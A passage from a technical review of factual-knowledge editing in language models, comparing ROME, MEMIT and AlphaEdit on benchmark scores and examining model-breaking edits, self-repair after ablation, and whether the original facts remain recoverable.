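- The neighbourhood score is the share of prompts about neighbouring subjects on which the old object, which is still correct there, remains more likely than the new one.

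The following results date from 2022 and cover 7,500 records for GPT-2 XL and 2,000 for GPT-J. Each edit started from the original model.

| Model and editor | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, unedited | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| GPT-2 XL, constrained fine-tuning | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-2 XL, ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |
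| GPT-J, unedited | 16.3 | 18.6 | 83.0 |
| GPT-J, ROME | 99.9 | 99.1 | 78.9 |

The unedited rows show that GPT-2 XL already preferred the false object in 22.2% of cases before any edit. It preferred the right answer for neighbours only 78.1% of the time, so ROME's 75.4% is a loss of 2.7 points. Fine-tuning one layer matched ROME's efficacy but did much more damage to neighbours. Limiting the size of the weight changes protected the neighbours, but the edit then worked on fewer than half of the rewordings.

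These scores record only which of two objects is more likely, not by how much. In GPT-2 XL after a ROME edit, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 97.9 percentage points on the edited prompt but by only 62.7 on rewordings. The scores also cannot show whether the old object can be recovered by other means.

Results from generated text are more mixed. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL generated text that placed Loch Lomond near the island, although this Scottish lake was not part of the edit. Fifteen volunteers compared texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, across 50 facts. They were 1.8 times more likely to judge the ROME text more consistent with the new fact, but they found it somewhat less fluent.

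The other standard dataset, zsRE (zero-shot relation extraction), consists of questions with real answers. Each of the 10,000 records in the 2022 test has a question, a rewording and an unrelated question. Scoring is stricter than on CounterFact in one respect, because the correct answer must be the model's top choice, not just more likely than one alternative. In GPT-2 XL, ROME raised accuracy on the edited question from 22.2% to 99.8%. Accuracy on the unrelated question was 24.2% before and after. This is weak evidence that the edit left other facts intact, since every editor in the comparison scored between 23.2% and 24.9%, including those that badly damaged facts about neighbouring subjects on CounterFact. The unrelated questions are drawn at random, and an edit is most likely to affect similar subjects.

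### Single edits that break the model

Some ROME edits change the intended fact but badly damage the model's other abilities. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-J separately with each CounterFact record and measured each edited model's perplexity (how poorly it predicts text) on 50 ordinary sentences. Most edits barely changed perplexity, but some raised it enormously. The 30 models with the highest perplexity also did much worse on three standard language tasks. One edit, meant to insert the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter, left GPT-J producing meaningless text.

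This does not always show up in the usual scores. When the same study changed the maker of the software Motion from Apple to Microsoft in GPT-2 XL, the edit got a perfect score for leaving other facts alone, while a harmless edit scored zero. Yet perplexity was 6,274.74 after the Motion edit and 68.38 after the harmless one. Accuracy on PIQA, a two-choice test of everyday physical reasoning, was 54.6% after the Motion edit, barely above the 50% expected from guessing, and 70.8% after the harmless one.

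*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already found the same failure when making many edits in a row, and called the edits that cause it "disabling edits".

Two groups independently traced the failure to the code. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, noticed that the original implementation does not compute the formula in the paper. It uses the averaged key $k_*$ in some places and the key from the bare prompt, without any random opening, in others. Writing $k_o$ for the bare key, the code adds

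$$\Delta_{\text{code}} = \frac{(v_* - Wk_o)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_o}.$$

Multiplying this by $k_o$ shows that the edited layer returns exactly $v_*$ for the bare key. The edited prompt therefore still gets the intended value, which helps explain why the efficacy score didn't reveal the problem. In the correct formula, the denominator is $k_*^{\top}C^{-1}k_*$, which is always positive and is small only if the key is small. With two different keys, the denominator can be close to zero even when both keys are large, and dividing by it then makes the update huge.

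In the two-dimensional example, with $k_* = (1, 1)$ and $v_* = (3, 1)$ as before, a bare key of $(2, -0.4)$ makes the denominator 0.25 × 2 − 0.4 = 0.1 and the gap $(1, 1.4)$, so Λ becomes $(10, 14)$. The rare key $(0, 1)$ then moves by a distance of about 17, compared with 1.6 under the correct formula.

*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) measured these quantities in real models. In GPT-2 XL, the average size of the denominator was 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for edits that broke the model. The numerators differed only by a factor of about two.

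They also found why the two keys differ so much in a few cases. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, almost every damaging edit had a one-token subject at the start of the prompt, as in "Motion, a product manufactured by". The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its internal vectors are quite unlike those of later tokens. Adding a random opening moves the subject away from the first position, so only the averaged key looks normal. "The Space Needle" would not cause this problem, because "Needle" is never the first token.

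Llama and Mistral models avoid most such cases because their tokenizers place a special token before the text. When Yang and colleagues removed that token, these models broke too. Llama2-7b broke on 21 of the 21,919 CounterFact records even with the token in place. The subjects in those 21 records all end in a full stop, and Yang and colleagues do not explain these cases.

### The r-ROME repair

Gupta and colleagues corrected the code to use the averaged key throughout and called the result r-ROME. Datta and colleagues used r-ROME in their search for the best layers. Yang and colleagues made the same correction and called it C-ROME. On the records that had broken GPT-2 XL, the correction lowered the highest perplexity after an edit from 26,084.66 to 70.71, close to the unedited model's 68.77.

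The table below gives the scores Gupta and colleagues obtained on 5,000 CounterFact facts in GPT-J, first with a fresh copy of the model for each edit and then with all the edits accumulating in one model.

| GPT-J | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original code, separate edits | 99.92 | 96.29 | 75.80 |
| r-ROME, separate edits | 99.74 | 99.09 | 80.62 |
| Original code, accumulated edits | 62.43 | 59.12 | 52.05 |
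| r-ROME, accumulated edits | 97.92 | 96.23 | 59.52 |

The repair greatly improves accumulated edits, because with the original code a single bad record ruins the model and erases all the earlier edits. Its benefit for separate edits is doubtful. The baseline of 96.29 for rewordings is lower than the 99.1 that Meng and colleagues reported for GPT-J in 2022, and in GPT-2 XL r-ROME scored slightly below the original code on rewordings (95.75 against 96.38). Accumulated edits also still damage other facts after the repair. Choosing between two answers at random would give a neighbourhood score of 50, so a score of 59.52 means that the model has lost much of what it knew about neighbouring subjects.

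With consistent keys, the records that used to break the model no longer do so, but most of the edits on them fail. Yang and colleagues found that the edit succeeded on only 5.19% of these records in GPT-2 XL and 30.59% in GPT-J. The update now fits the averaged key, but the bare prompt produces a very different one. Putting a random opening before the prompt at test time raised success to 100% in both models, but whoever uses the model has to add such an opening. Gupta and colleagues also tried using the bare key throughout (p-ROME). This performed well on the edited prompt, but the paraphrase score in GPT-2 XL fell to 88.67.

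Anyone running ROME should therefore check which version of the update their software computes. Comparing each update's size with that of normal edits is an easy way to catch a damaging one before applying it. Measuring perplexity on a few dozen ordinary sentences after the edit is a useful second check. Confirming that the edit took effect is also worthwhile when the subject opens a sentence.

### MEMIT: many facts across several layers

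ROME calculates an update for one fact at a time. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) introduced MEMIT to insert thousands of facts together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes both methods as versions of the same objective: preserving old associations while memorising new ones. ROME requires the edited weights to produce the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows some error on new facts and balances it against errors on old ones.

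Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys, and let the columns of *R* be the gaps between the desired and current outputs. Within one layer, MEMIT adds

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}.$$

The matrix $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a constant that is typically 15,000. Here the scale does matter, because a larger constant gives the old associations more weight. For a single fact, the formula gives ROME's update multiplied by a factor less than 1. In the two-dimensional example, with $C_0 = C$, the factor is 5/9, so the first entry of the output rises from 1 to about 2.11 instead of 3.

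MEMIT also spreads the correction over several layers, 3 to 8 in GPT-J. It first searches for a vector that would produce the new object if it replaced the running vector at layer 8. It then changes one layer at a time, starting from layer 3. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the difference between the two vectors, layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after changing each layer, because the change affects the keys of the layers above.

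With 10,000 CounterFact edits in GPT-J, MEMIT scored 98.9 for efficacy, 88.6 for paraphrases and 73.7 for neighbours. ROME, applied one fact after another, scored about 50 on all three and began to deteriorate at 32 edits. This 2022 comparison used the original ROME code, so disabling edits probably account for part of the gap. With few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on paraphrases, which *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* attributes to ROME's exact constraint.

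### AlphaEdit: staying out of directions already in use

When edits accumulate, even small disturbances to other facts add up. AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, proposed, tries to remove the disturbance instead of keeping it small. It takes 100,000 facts from Wikipedia, computes their keys $K_0$, and works out which directions in the space of keys these facts use. The eigenvectors of $K_0K_0^{\top}$ give the directions, and the eigenvalues show how strongly the facts use each one. AlphaEdit keeps only the directions with eigenvalues of at most 0.01 and builds a projection matrix *P* that discards everything else. For a batch of new facts it then adds

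$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1},$$

where the columns of $K_p$ are the keys of earlier edits and *I* is the identity matrix. If the discarded directions really cover all the preserved keys, then $\Delta K_0 = 0$, and the layer's output for those keys doesn't change at all.

In the two-dimensional example, AlphaEdit would make no edit because both directions are in use. If ordinary text never used the second direction, *C* would have 4 and 0 on its diagonal. AlphaEdit would then leave the output for the common key $(1, 0)$ unchanged and make the whole correction through the second entry of the subject's key. The term *I* limits the size of the update, so the first entry of the subject's output would reach 2 instead of 3. This kind of edit requires the subject's key to have a usable component in directions that other facts hardly use.

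Fang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits in each of three models, in batches of 100. In LLaMA3-8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.90 on efficacy, 94.22 on paraphrases and 67.88 on neighbours, while MEMIT scored 65.65, 64.65 and 51.56. The difference was much smaller in GPT-J, where MEMIT reached 98.55 on efficacy. AlphaEdit still lowered LLaMA3-8B's neighbourhood score by more than 21 points, from 89.48 before editing, which shows the limits of its mathematical guarantee. Directions with small eigenvalues are seldom completely unused, and the guarantee covers only the sampled facts, which may not include the edited subject's neighbours.

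Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reran the published code. They obtained nearly the same three scores for all three models, including 99.25, 93.40 and 68.96 for LLaMA3-8B. They could not reproduce the quality of the generated text. LLaMA3-8B scored 3.44 for how well its text fits the new fact, against the published 32.40, and the edited models often wrote incoherently. A fault in the code's text generator explained part of this, but the text was still incoherent after they replaced the generator, and they couldn't tell whether the edits or another fault in the code caused this.

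They also tried five newer models. AlphaEdit worked in Qwen2.5-3B, with an efficacy score of 99.80, and in two small Llama models. It failed in Gemma2-2B (45.25) and Phi3-3.8B (48.85). The Phi-3 result shows little about the method, because the unedited model already scored 46.35, which suggests a problem with the test. For Gemma-2, Suresh and Hariharan suspect the cause is a normalisation step that rescales the MLP's output before it is added to the residual stream. That step can't block every method in this family, since Friedman and Song edited the same model with MEMIT.

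Finally, they continued to 10,000 edits in four models. After 5,000 edits, efficacy was about 48% or 49% in all four, which they take as a sign that the layer may be running out of free directions. But in GPT-J it was back at 97.83% after 10,000, and a layer with no free directions left should not recover when it receives more edits. They leave open whether the recovery is real or an artefact of the evaluation. LLaMA3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed more steadily, falling from about 0.6 to about 0.1 over the 10,000 edits.

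## How the rest of the network keeps the old answer available

Whether "Seattle" is recoverable after an edit depends on what the unedited parts of the network can do. Most of the evidence comes from unedited models. Some experiments disable one component and measure how much of the loss later components make up, and others look for different sets of layers that can produce the same answer. Two studies from 2026 look inside edited models.

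### Self-repair after a component is disabled

Researchers often test what a component does by ablating it, which means replacing its output during a run with something uninformative. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues did this in *The Hydra Effect* (2023) to each attention and MLP layer of a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 CounterFact prompts. At the last token of the prompt, they replaced the layer's output with its output for other prompts. They used 15 replacements each time because a single replacement gave noisy results.

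One study compared two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's top answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers have reacted. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers may also need the missing output.

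Later layers partly compensated for the ablation. In one example, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer after attention layer 18 was ablated. McGrath and colleagues call this the Hydra effect. Many late MLP layers lower the leading answer's score in the intact model, and they helped compensate by lowering it less after an ablation.

McGrath and colleagues measured the total reaction by adding up the changes in the direct effects of all later layers. In the middle of the network, where the reaction was strongest, it restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the lost direct effect explained 92% of the variation in the reaction. On average, repair was incomplete for every attention layer past layer 13. After ablations in earlier layers, much of the repair came from other attention layers, but by layer 23 almost all of it came from MLP layers.

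These results also ruled out dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, as the explanation. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) had suggested it after seeing similar behaviour in GPT-2 small, but the Chinchilla model repaired itself although it was trained without dropout. Why training produces this ability is still unclear, since a model in ordinary use never loses a layer.

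### Why the repair is partial and uneven

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads instead of whole layers, and used ordinary training text instead of factual prompts. They define self-repair as the gap between the actual change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect (DE):

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

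If a head adds 0.5 to the score and its ablation lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

When many of the heads in the later layers of several model families were removed, later components compensated on average, but the amount of this self-repair varied widely from one token to the next, even for the same head. On some tokens the later components restored very little, and on others they overshot, so that the model predicted the token better without the head. An average such as 70% is therefore a poor predictor of what would happen for a particular fact.

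Some of the repair is a side effect of normalisation. Before the model turns its final vector into scores, a step called LayerNorm divides the vector by a number proportional to its length. A head that helps the correct answer usually points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the vector, so removing it makes the vector shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, and every remaining contribution grows. Writing *S* and *S′* for the divisor before and after the ablation, and assuming that no later component reacts, the change in score is

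$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}}.$$

If the correct token has a score of 10, the head supplies 0.5 of it, and *S/S′* is 1.02, then the first term is +0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the score falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. For one head in Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda found a ratio above 1 on 90.66% of the tokens where the head mattered most. They estimate that this effect offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat the figure as only a rough indication.

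Another mechanism, called anti-erasure, involves neurons that partly cancel what earlier components have written. Suppose a head adds *x* to a token's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7*x*, for a net gain of 0.3*x*. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the score falls by only 0.3*x*. The other 0.7*x* counts as self-repair, even though no other component has taken over the head's function.

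A few neurons can account for much of this repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per MLP layer, the neuron with the largest repair effect offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. But the neurons differ between prompts. For a head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten with the largest repair effects on more than 16% of tokens. Disabling the same few neurons for every prompt therefore wouldn't prevent this kind of repair.

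### Backups and counterweights

Later work disagrees about how much self-repair involves real backups. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that most of it comes from "counterweights", components whose opposition is already present in the intact model and weakens when what they oppose disappears. The paper reexamined Wang and colleagues' task, in which a model completes a sentence with the name of the indirect object. Seven heads followed the paper's proposed law relating a head's response to the size of the ablation, and all seven were counterweights.

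Models also seem to have backup heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes an experiment that removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time. As more heads were removed, the backup heads contributed more, and the heads that normally suppress the answer weakened until they had almost no effect.

Backups are hard to find before the primary components are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) tested how well two rankings of the attention heads in GPT-2 small identified eight known backup heads. Ranking the heads by the effect of ablating each one alone gave an AUC of 0.60, where 1 means that every backup ranks above every other head and 0.5 is the expected result of a random order. Ranking them by how much their importance grew after three primary heads were removed gave 0.94. Disabling one component at a time is therefore likely to miss some of the sources of "Seattle".

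### How an edit differs from an ablation

The figures for self-repair don't apply directly to edits, partly because an edit replaces a signal instead of only removing one.

One difference is that McGrath and colleagues ablated layers at the last token of the prompt, while ROME edits an MLP layer at the last subject token. A layer's output at the last prompt token feeds straight into the final scores, but what ROME writes at the subject token can reach the answer only through attention. The 70% figure is therefore not an estimate of how much of an edited fact comes back.

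ROME's search for the new value runs through the later layers, so any repair or opposition in those layers has already influenced the value it finds. Self-repair therefore should not be able to undo the edit on prompts like those used in the search, but it can matter on prompts where the new signal is weaker or the old one is stronger.

Finally, ablations can produce internal states that no real input would produce, and Rushing and Nanda warn that some self-repair may be only an artifact of this. They also discuss the iterative inference hypothesis, which says that each layer reduces the errors remaining in the running vector's current answer. A later head would then make a correction only if no earlier head had made it. If this is right, an ablation leaves an error for a backup head to correct, whereas an edit that writes "Paris" leaves no apparent error. Their evidence is preliminary, and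 they note that some basic heads, such as those that continue repeated sequences, don't seem to have backups.

As a made-up example of how these effects add together, suppose "Seattle" gets 1 unit of support from the layer to be edited and 3 units from the other layers.

1. Before the edit, "Seattle" has 4 and "Paris" has 0.
2. Cutting the edited layer's contribution leaves "Seattle" with 3.
3. If self-repair restores half of what was lost, "Seattle" rises to 3.5.
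4. If the edit also adds 6 to "Paris", "Paris" wins by 2.5.
5. If something halves the new signal to 3, "Paris" loses by 0.5.

If a key only half matches the stored one, the edited layer also returns half of its old contribution, so "Seattle" does slightly better than in the last step. Prompts can also bring the old answer back by adding support for it.

In this example, self-repair changes the outcome only if the new signal is between 3 and 3.5. The 3 points from the other layers matter much more, and those layers already supplied them before the edit.

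### More than one path to the same fact

Hochman and colleagues studied where such support could come from. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, each on 2,000 CounterFact prompts that the model answered correctly with a single token. Their running example is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", answered by "German". They wanted to know which layers have to process "Angela Merkel" before the model can give that answer.

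The first step was a procedure called locking, which copies the subject's vectors after some layer into all the higher layers at the same position, so that those layers do no further processing of the subject. The earliest layer at which the model can be locked and still answer "German" is where it has computed enough about the subject to answer. On average, this was layer 4.61 of 32 in Llama and layer 7.97 of 36 in Qwen.

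To find out which of the layers up to that point are necessary, they used a procedure called isolating:

1. Run the model on a matching prompt with a different answer, such as one about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Save the vectors at the subject's position.
2. Choose a set of layers as a candidate path. Pass Merkel's token vectors to the first layer in the set, and pass each layer's output directly to the next layer in the set.
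3. Give every skipped layer the saved vectors for Gates.
4. Check whether the model still answers "German". If it does, the skipped layers were not needed for processing Merkel.

The search builds the path in steps, each skipping as many layers as possible. To look for an alternative path, Hochman and colleagues repeated the search but let it continue past the layer where processing could normally stop.

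| Average or share | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the minimal path | 5.91 | 7.97 |
| Minimal paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Steps in the alternative path | 9.47 | 10.47 |
| Layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.93 | 18.06 |

The step counts include the token vectors as one step. Most facts needed several layers, so a single MLP layer is unlikely to store the whole association. Paths in Qwen often skipped layers, but two-thirds of the paths in Llama ran through consecutive layers.

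Alternative paths were longer than minimal paths and ended much deeper in the network. An alternative path only has to differ from the minimal one, so the two may share some layers. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the beginning of the minimal path to the end of the alternative one and still get the right answer.

This suggests two ways the old answer could survive an edit. First, the model may have computed it before the edit takes effect. ROME commonly edits layer 5 in LLaMA2-7B. If that depth also suits Llama 3.1 8B, the model has often finished computing the old attribute by the time the edited layer acts, and layers up to about 14 may be able to compute it again afterwards.

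Information about the old answer may also move from the subject's position to later tokens before the edited layer. In 50.1% of the minimal paths in Llama, at least one layer had to send information about the subject to later tokens before the path was complete. A correction at the last token of "Needle" can't change what earlier layers have already sent from that position.

How deep the alternative paths go depends partly on the method. When Hochman and colleagues fed the skipped layers the subject's own earlier vectors instead of vectors for the wrong person, the number of steps hardly changed, but the paths ended later, at layer 17.73 in Llama and 20.87 in Qwen. Their search covers only a few of the possible combinations, so there may be more paths than it found.

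A larger doubt, which Hochman and colleagues leave open, is that the alternative paths may be leftovers from training that the model never uses unless someone intervenes. They also didn't edit the models. A direct test would edit a fact on its minimal path and then check whether the alternative path still leads to the old object.

### One mask that reverses many edits

Holmov and colleagues asked whether deleting one fixed set of weights from edited models could undo many different edits. If each edit depended only on changes specific to its own fact, no such set should exist.

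They multiply the edited down-projection matrix, entry by entry, by a mask of ones and zeros with the same shape. A one leaves the weight alone, and a zero deletes it, including the part that was there before the edit.

They trained one mask on 3,000 ROME edits from CounterFact, each made separately. During training, they swapped in the edited matrix for each fact in turn and adjusted only the mask. The training objective rewarded masks that made the old object more likely than the new one. It penalised masks that deleted more than 10% of the weights or moved the model's predictions away from those of the unedited model. They tested the mask on 1,700 other edits involving the same ten relations. For MEMIT, they inserted 1,000 facts together, trained a mask on the last edited layer, and tested it on a batch of 1,000 different facts.

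The table gives the results for edits held out from training. An edit counts as reversed if the old object is again more likely than the new one. The last column is the share of prompts on which the masked model's top prediction matched the unedited model's.

| Editor and model | Weights deleted | Edits reversed | Top prediction matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 79% | 72% |
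| ROME, Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, LLaMA-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 70% | 60% |

Before masking, the edited models preferred the old object in at most 7.2% of cases. For ten relations that were not in its training data, the ROME mask also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in LLaMA-3.2.

These results are good evidence that the edits did not remove the old facts. The mask contains no information about the held-out facts, so if applying it makes the model prefer the old object again, that preference must come from weights the model still has. Learned recovery prefixes apply a similar idea to the model's input instead of its weights.

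### How much knowledge came back

Reversal is a weaker result than it sounds, because for many facts it only restores a slight preference between two unlikely answers. Before editing, GPT-2 XL gave the old objects a mean probability of only 0.045, so at most 9% of them can have had a probability of one half or more. After a ROME edit, the new objects had a mean probability of 0.866. For many facts, the unedited model might never have produced the old object by itself.

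The last column of the table has the same problem. If the unedited model's top prediction was "the", restoring it counts as a match but recovers no knowledge.

In LLaMA-3.2 the probabilities are too low to interpret. They averaged about 0.000025 for old objects before editing and 0.0002 for new objects afterward. A successful edit should make the new object far more likely than that. The measurement may have used the wrong token, such as the version of a word without its leading space.

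The score for a perfect reversal is also unclear. Meng and colleagues found that unedited GPT-2 XL gives the true object a higher probability than the false one on only about 78% of CounterFact records. On a similar sample, subtracting the edit exactly would also score about 78%, so the mask's 82% could be as good as a complete undo. The mask can score higher than a complete undo because it is trained to make the old object more probable, even where the original model did not.

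Holmov and colleagues have therefore shown that the model's earlier preferences mostly survive a ROME or MEMIT edit. A sample limited to facts the model answered correctly before the edit would show more clearly how often well-known facts survive. Hase and colleagues used such a sample for their editing experiments, and Hochman and colleagues used one for their paths.

### Whether edits depend on excess attention

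Holmov and colleagues attribute the suppression to "overattention", the excess attention that later layers pay to the edited layer's signal.

Their evidence comes from the logit lens, a method that converts a single layer's output into token scores. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer contributed 4.55 to the new object's score, 35 times the baseline of 0.13. The contributions of later attention layers also jumped. In LLaMA-3.2 the jump came later, at layers 19 to 21. The later MLP layers made broadly similar contributions for original and edited facts, and Holmov and colleagues interpret this as a sign that these layers still process the old knowledge. MEMIT produced the same pattern with smaller changes in each edited layer. Applying the mask removed the jump in attention contributions in both models.

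But these measurements show what attention layers add to a score, which can change even when the attention weights stay the same. A head's output depends on the weight it gives to a position and the vector at that position. Suppose a head gives "Needle" a weight of 0.4 before and after an edit. If the vector there carries five times as much of the signal for "Paris" after the edit, the head contributes five times as much to the score for "Paris".

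An experiment could separate the two explanations by fixing all the attention weights at their values from before the edit while still passing the edited vectors through. If the model still answered "Paris", the edit wouldn't need any extra attention to work. Some edits do change attention weights. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), cited by Holmov and colleagues, found excessive attention scores on edited subjects, but they linked these scores to damage to unrelated facts and didn't show that edits depend on them.

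The effect of the mask doesn't establish why the later attention layers' contributions were large either. In GPT-2 XL, the mask also removed the spike at the edited MLP layer. Without that signal, later attention layers have less to copy, so their contributions should fall regardless of what made them large.

A simpler account is that the mask disables the edit in a layer the model can do without, and the rest of the network then supplies the old preference. Several of the results fit this:

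- The models tolerate the deletions fairly well. In LLaMA-3.2, perplexity was 9.59 after ROME edits and 10.14 with the mask. In GPT-2 XL, where the edits themselves had raised it from 17.80 to 44.51, the mask brought it down to 25.68.
- Holmov and colleagues also tried deleting the largest weights in the edited matrix. This reversed far more edits when they set those weights to zero than when they restored their values from before the edit. Some of the reversal must then come from damaging the layer and not from undoing the edit.
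- When they pruned whole columns of the matrix, they had to remove 90–100% before reversal reached 90%. They describe the result in the same terms for zeroing and for restoring weights. If it holds for zeroing, the model preferred the old object even with almost none of the layer's MLP left.

The comparisons cover four ways of choosing which weights to prune, but not random choice. A random mask that matches the trained mask's number of deleted weights in each column would show how much of the reversal comes from deleting that many weights, regardless of which ones.

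Only 18% of the weights the mask deletes are ones that ROME had changed strongly, and in GPT-2 XL the average change at the deleted positions is a tenth of the overall average. Deleting the most strongly changed weights also reversed over 90% of edits, but this required deleting 30% of the matrix. The trained mask is more selective, and many of its deletions fall on a few of the layer's 1,600 output dimensions. For example, it deletes 74.6% of the weights for dimension 214.

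This suggests that different ROME edits have something in common, perhaps a shared component in the vectors they write into the residual stream. A mask could exploit that component whether or not attention is the reason edits succeed. Either way, the old preference comes back from parts of the network that ROME never changed, so the evidence for suppression doesn't depend on the theory about attention.

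### Editing with the mask in place

Holmov and colleagues also ran ROME with the mask active. The edit success rate fell from 98% to 38%, and the drop was consistent across relations. They conclude that the masked weights are necessary for edits to succeed.

The remaining 38% are evidence against this, because those edits worked without the masked weights. The failures may also reflect ROME's formula more than the layer. The formula spreads its update over the whole matrix, and the mask cancels part of that update, so the layer no longer returns the value that ROME computed.

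A different update could still return that value. The constraint $W'k_* = v_*$ gives one equation for each output dimension, requiring that dimension's weights, multiplied by the matching entries of the key, to add up to the required number. Each dimension in GPT-2 XL has 6,400 weights, and dimension 214, the most heavily masked, keeps about 1,600 of them. Changing one of these is enough to satisfy the equation if the matching entry of the key isn't zero. An editor that took the mask into account could spread the change over the remaining weights and meet the constraint exactly, though the edit might carry over less well to reworded prompts or do more damage elsewhere.

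Holmov and colleagues suggest using the mask to protect open models from unwanted edits. In the experiment, the mask stopped many attempts with standard ROME at the masked layer. It would give less protection against someone who knew about the mask or edited another layer.

### What attention and MLP layers do to the old object

Cao, Wang and Schütze (2026), in *The Anatomy of an Edit*, give a somewhat different account of edited models. They compared GPT-2 XL and LLaMA2-7B before and after editing with ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning and in-context editing, which states the new fact in the prompt without changing any weights. For each method they analysed about 50 successful and 50 failed edits, all on facts the unedited model got right.

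For each attention or MLP layer, they measured how much its output changes the log-probability of a token *y* when it joins the running vector *h* at the last token of the prompt:

$$C(y) = \log p(y \mid h + c) - \log p(y \mid h),$$

where *c* is the layer's output. They then subtracted the same quantity for the unedited model. A positive difference means that the layer supports the token more after the edit than before it.

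The new object gained most of its support from attention in the middle and late layers, which agrees with Holmov and colleagues. The old object lost support from both attention and MLP layers, mainly in the middle of the network. This fits less well with the claim that MLP layers keep processing the old fact much as before.

Part of the disagreement may come from using different measures. Probabilities add up to 1, so a layer that only promotes "Paris" also lowers the log-probability of "Seattle". Suppose these are the only two candidates and have equal scores. If a layer adds 2 to the score of "Paris", the probability of "Seattle" falls from 50% to about 12%, even though its own score hasn't changed. Cao and colleagues would count this as suppression, while the logit lens would show no change for "Seattle".

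That explanation fits LLaMA2-7B better than GPT-2 XL. In LLaMA2-7B, the MLP layers gave the new object modest support, so they could have lowered the old one in this indirect way. In GPT-2 XL they gave the new object hardly any support, so they may actually have reduced their support for the old object or promoted other tokens.

Neither result shows whether the old fact is still stored. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern for in-context editing, which doesn't change the weights, so the old fact must still be in them. A weight edit that shows this pattern could therefore have left the old fact intact too, but the pattern alone doesn't prove that it did.

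The attribution scores are also only observational, so Cao and colleagues tested the role of attention by intervening. They built an editing method that changes activations while the model runs, without changing the weights. In layers 15 to 40 of GPT-2 XL, it produced the new answer on 98.3% of the edited prompts when applied to attention outputs, but on 3.3% when applied to MLP outputs. Changing attention outputs is therefore an effective way to impose a new answer, although ROME may work differently.

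## What happens to an edit when other weights change

ROME computes each update for one subject's key in one model. Even an unchanged update can therefore lose most of its effect when fine-tuning changes the surrounding weights or when someone copies it into another model.

### How a changed key weakens the correction

Suppose the weights below the edited layer change, so that "Space Needle" produces the key $k'$ instead of $k_*$. The update then adds $a\,(v_* - Wk_*)$ instead of the full correction, where *a* is the match between the new key and the stored one:

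$$a = \frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k'}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}.$$

If the new key is at right angles to $C^{-1}k_*$, *a* is 0 and the edit does nothing.

In the two-dimensional example, $k_* = (1, 1)$, $C^{-1}k_* = (0.25, 1)$ and the full correction is $(2, 0)$. If training moves the key to $k' = (1.2, 0.4)$, then

$$a = \frac{0.25 \times 1.2 + 1 \times 0.4}{1.25} = \frac{0.7}{1.25} = 0.56.$$

The update now adds only $(1.12, 0)$, and the layer returns $(2.32, 0.4)$ where the edit was meant to produce $(3, 1)$.

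The old and new keys are still quite similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.89. The edit weakens more than this suggests because the key shrank in the direction that ordinary text uses less, and $C^{-1}$ gives that direction extra weight. The weighting that protects other subjects therefore makes the edit more sensitive to some changes in its own key. It can also make the edit less sensitive to other changes, as the table shows for two possible new keys.

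| How the update weights directions | *a* for $k' = (1.2, 0.4)$ | *a* for $k' = (0.4, 1.2)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Equally (*C* is the identity) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
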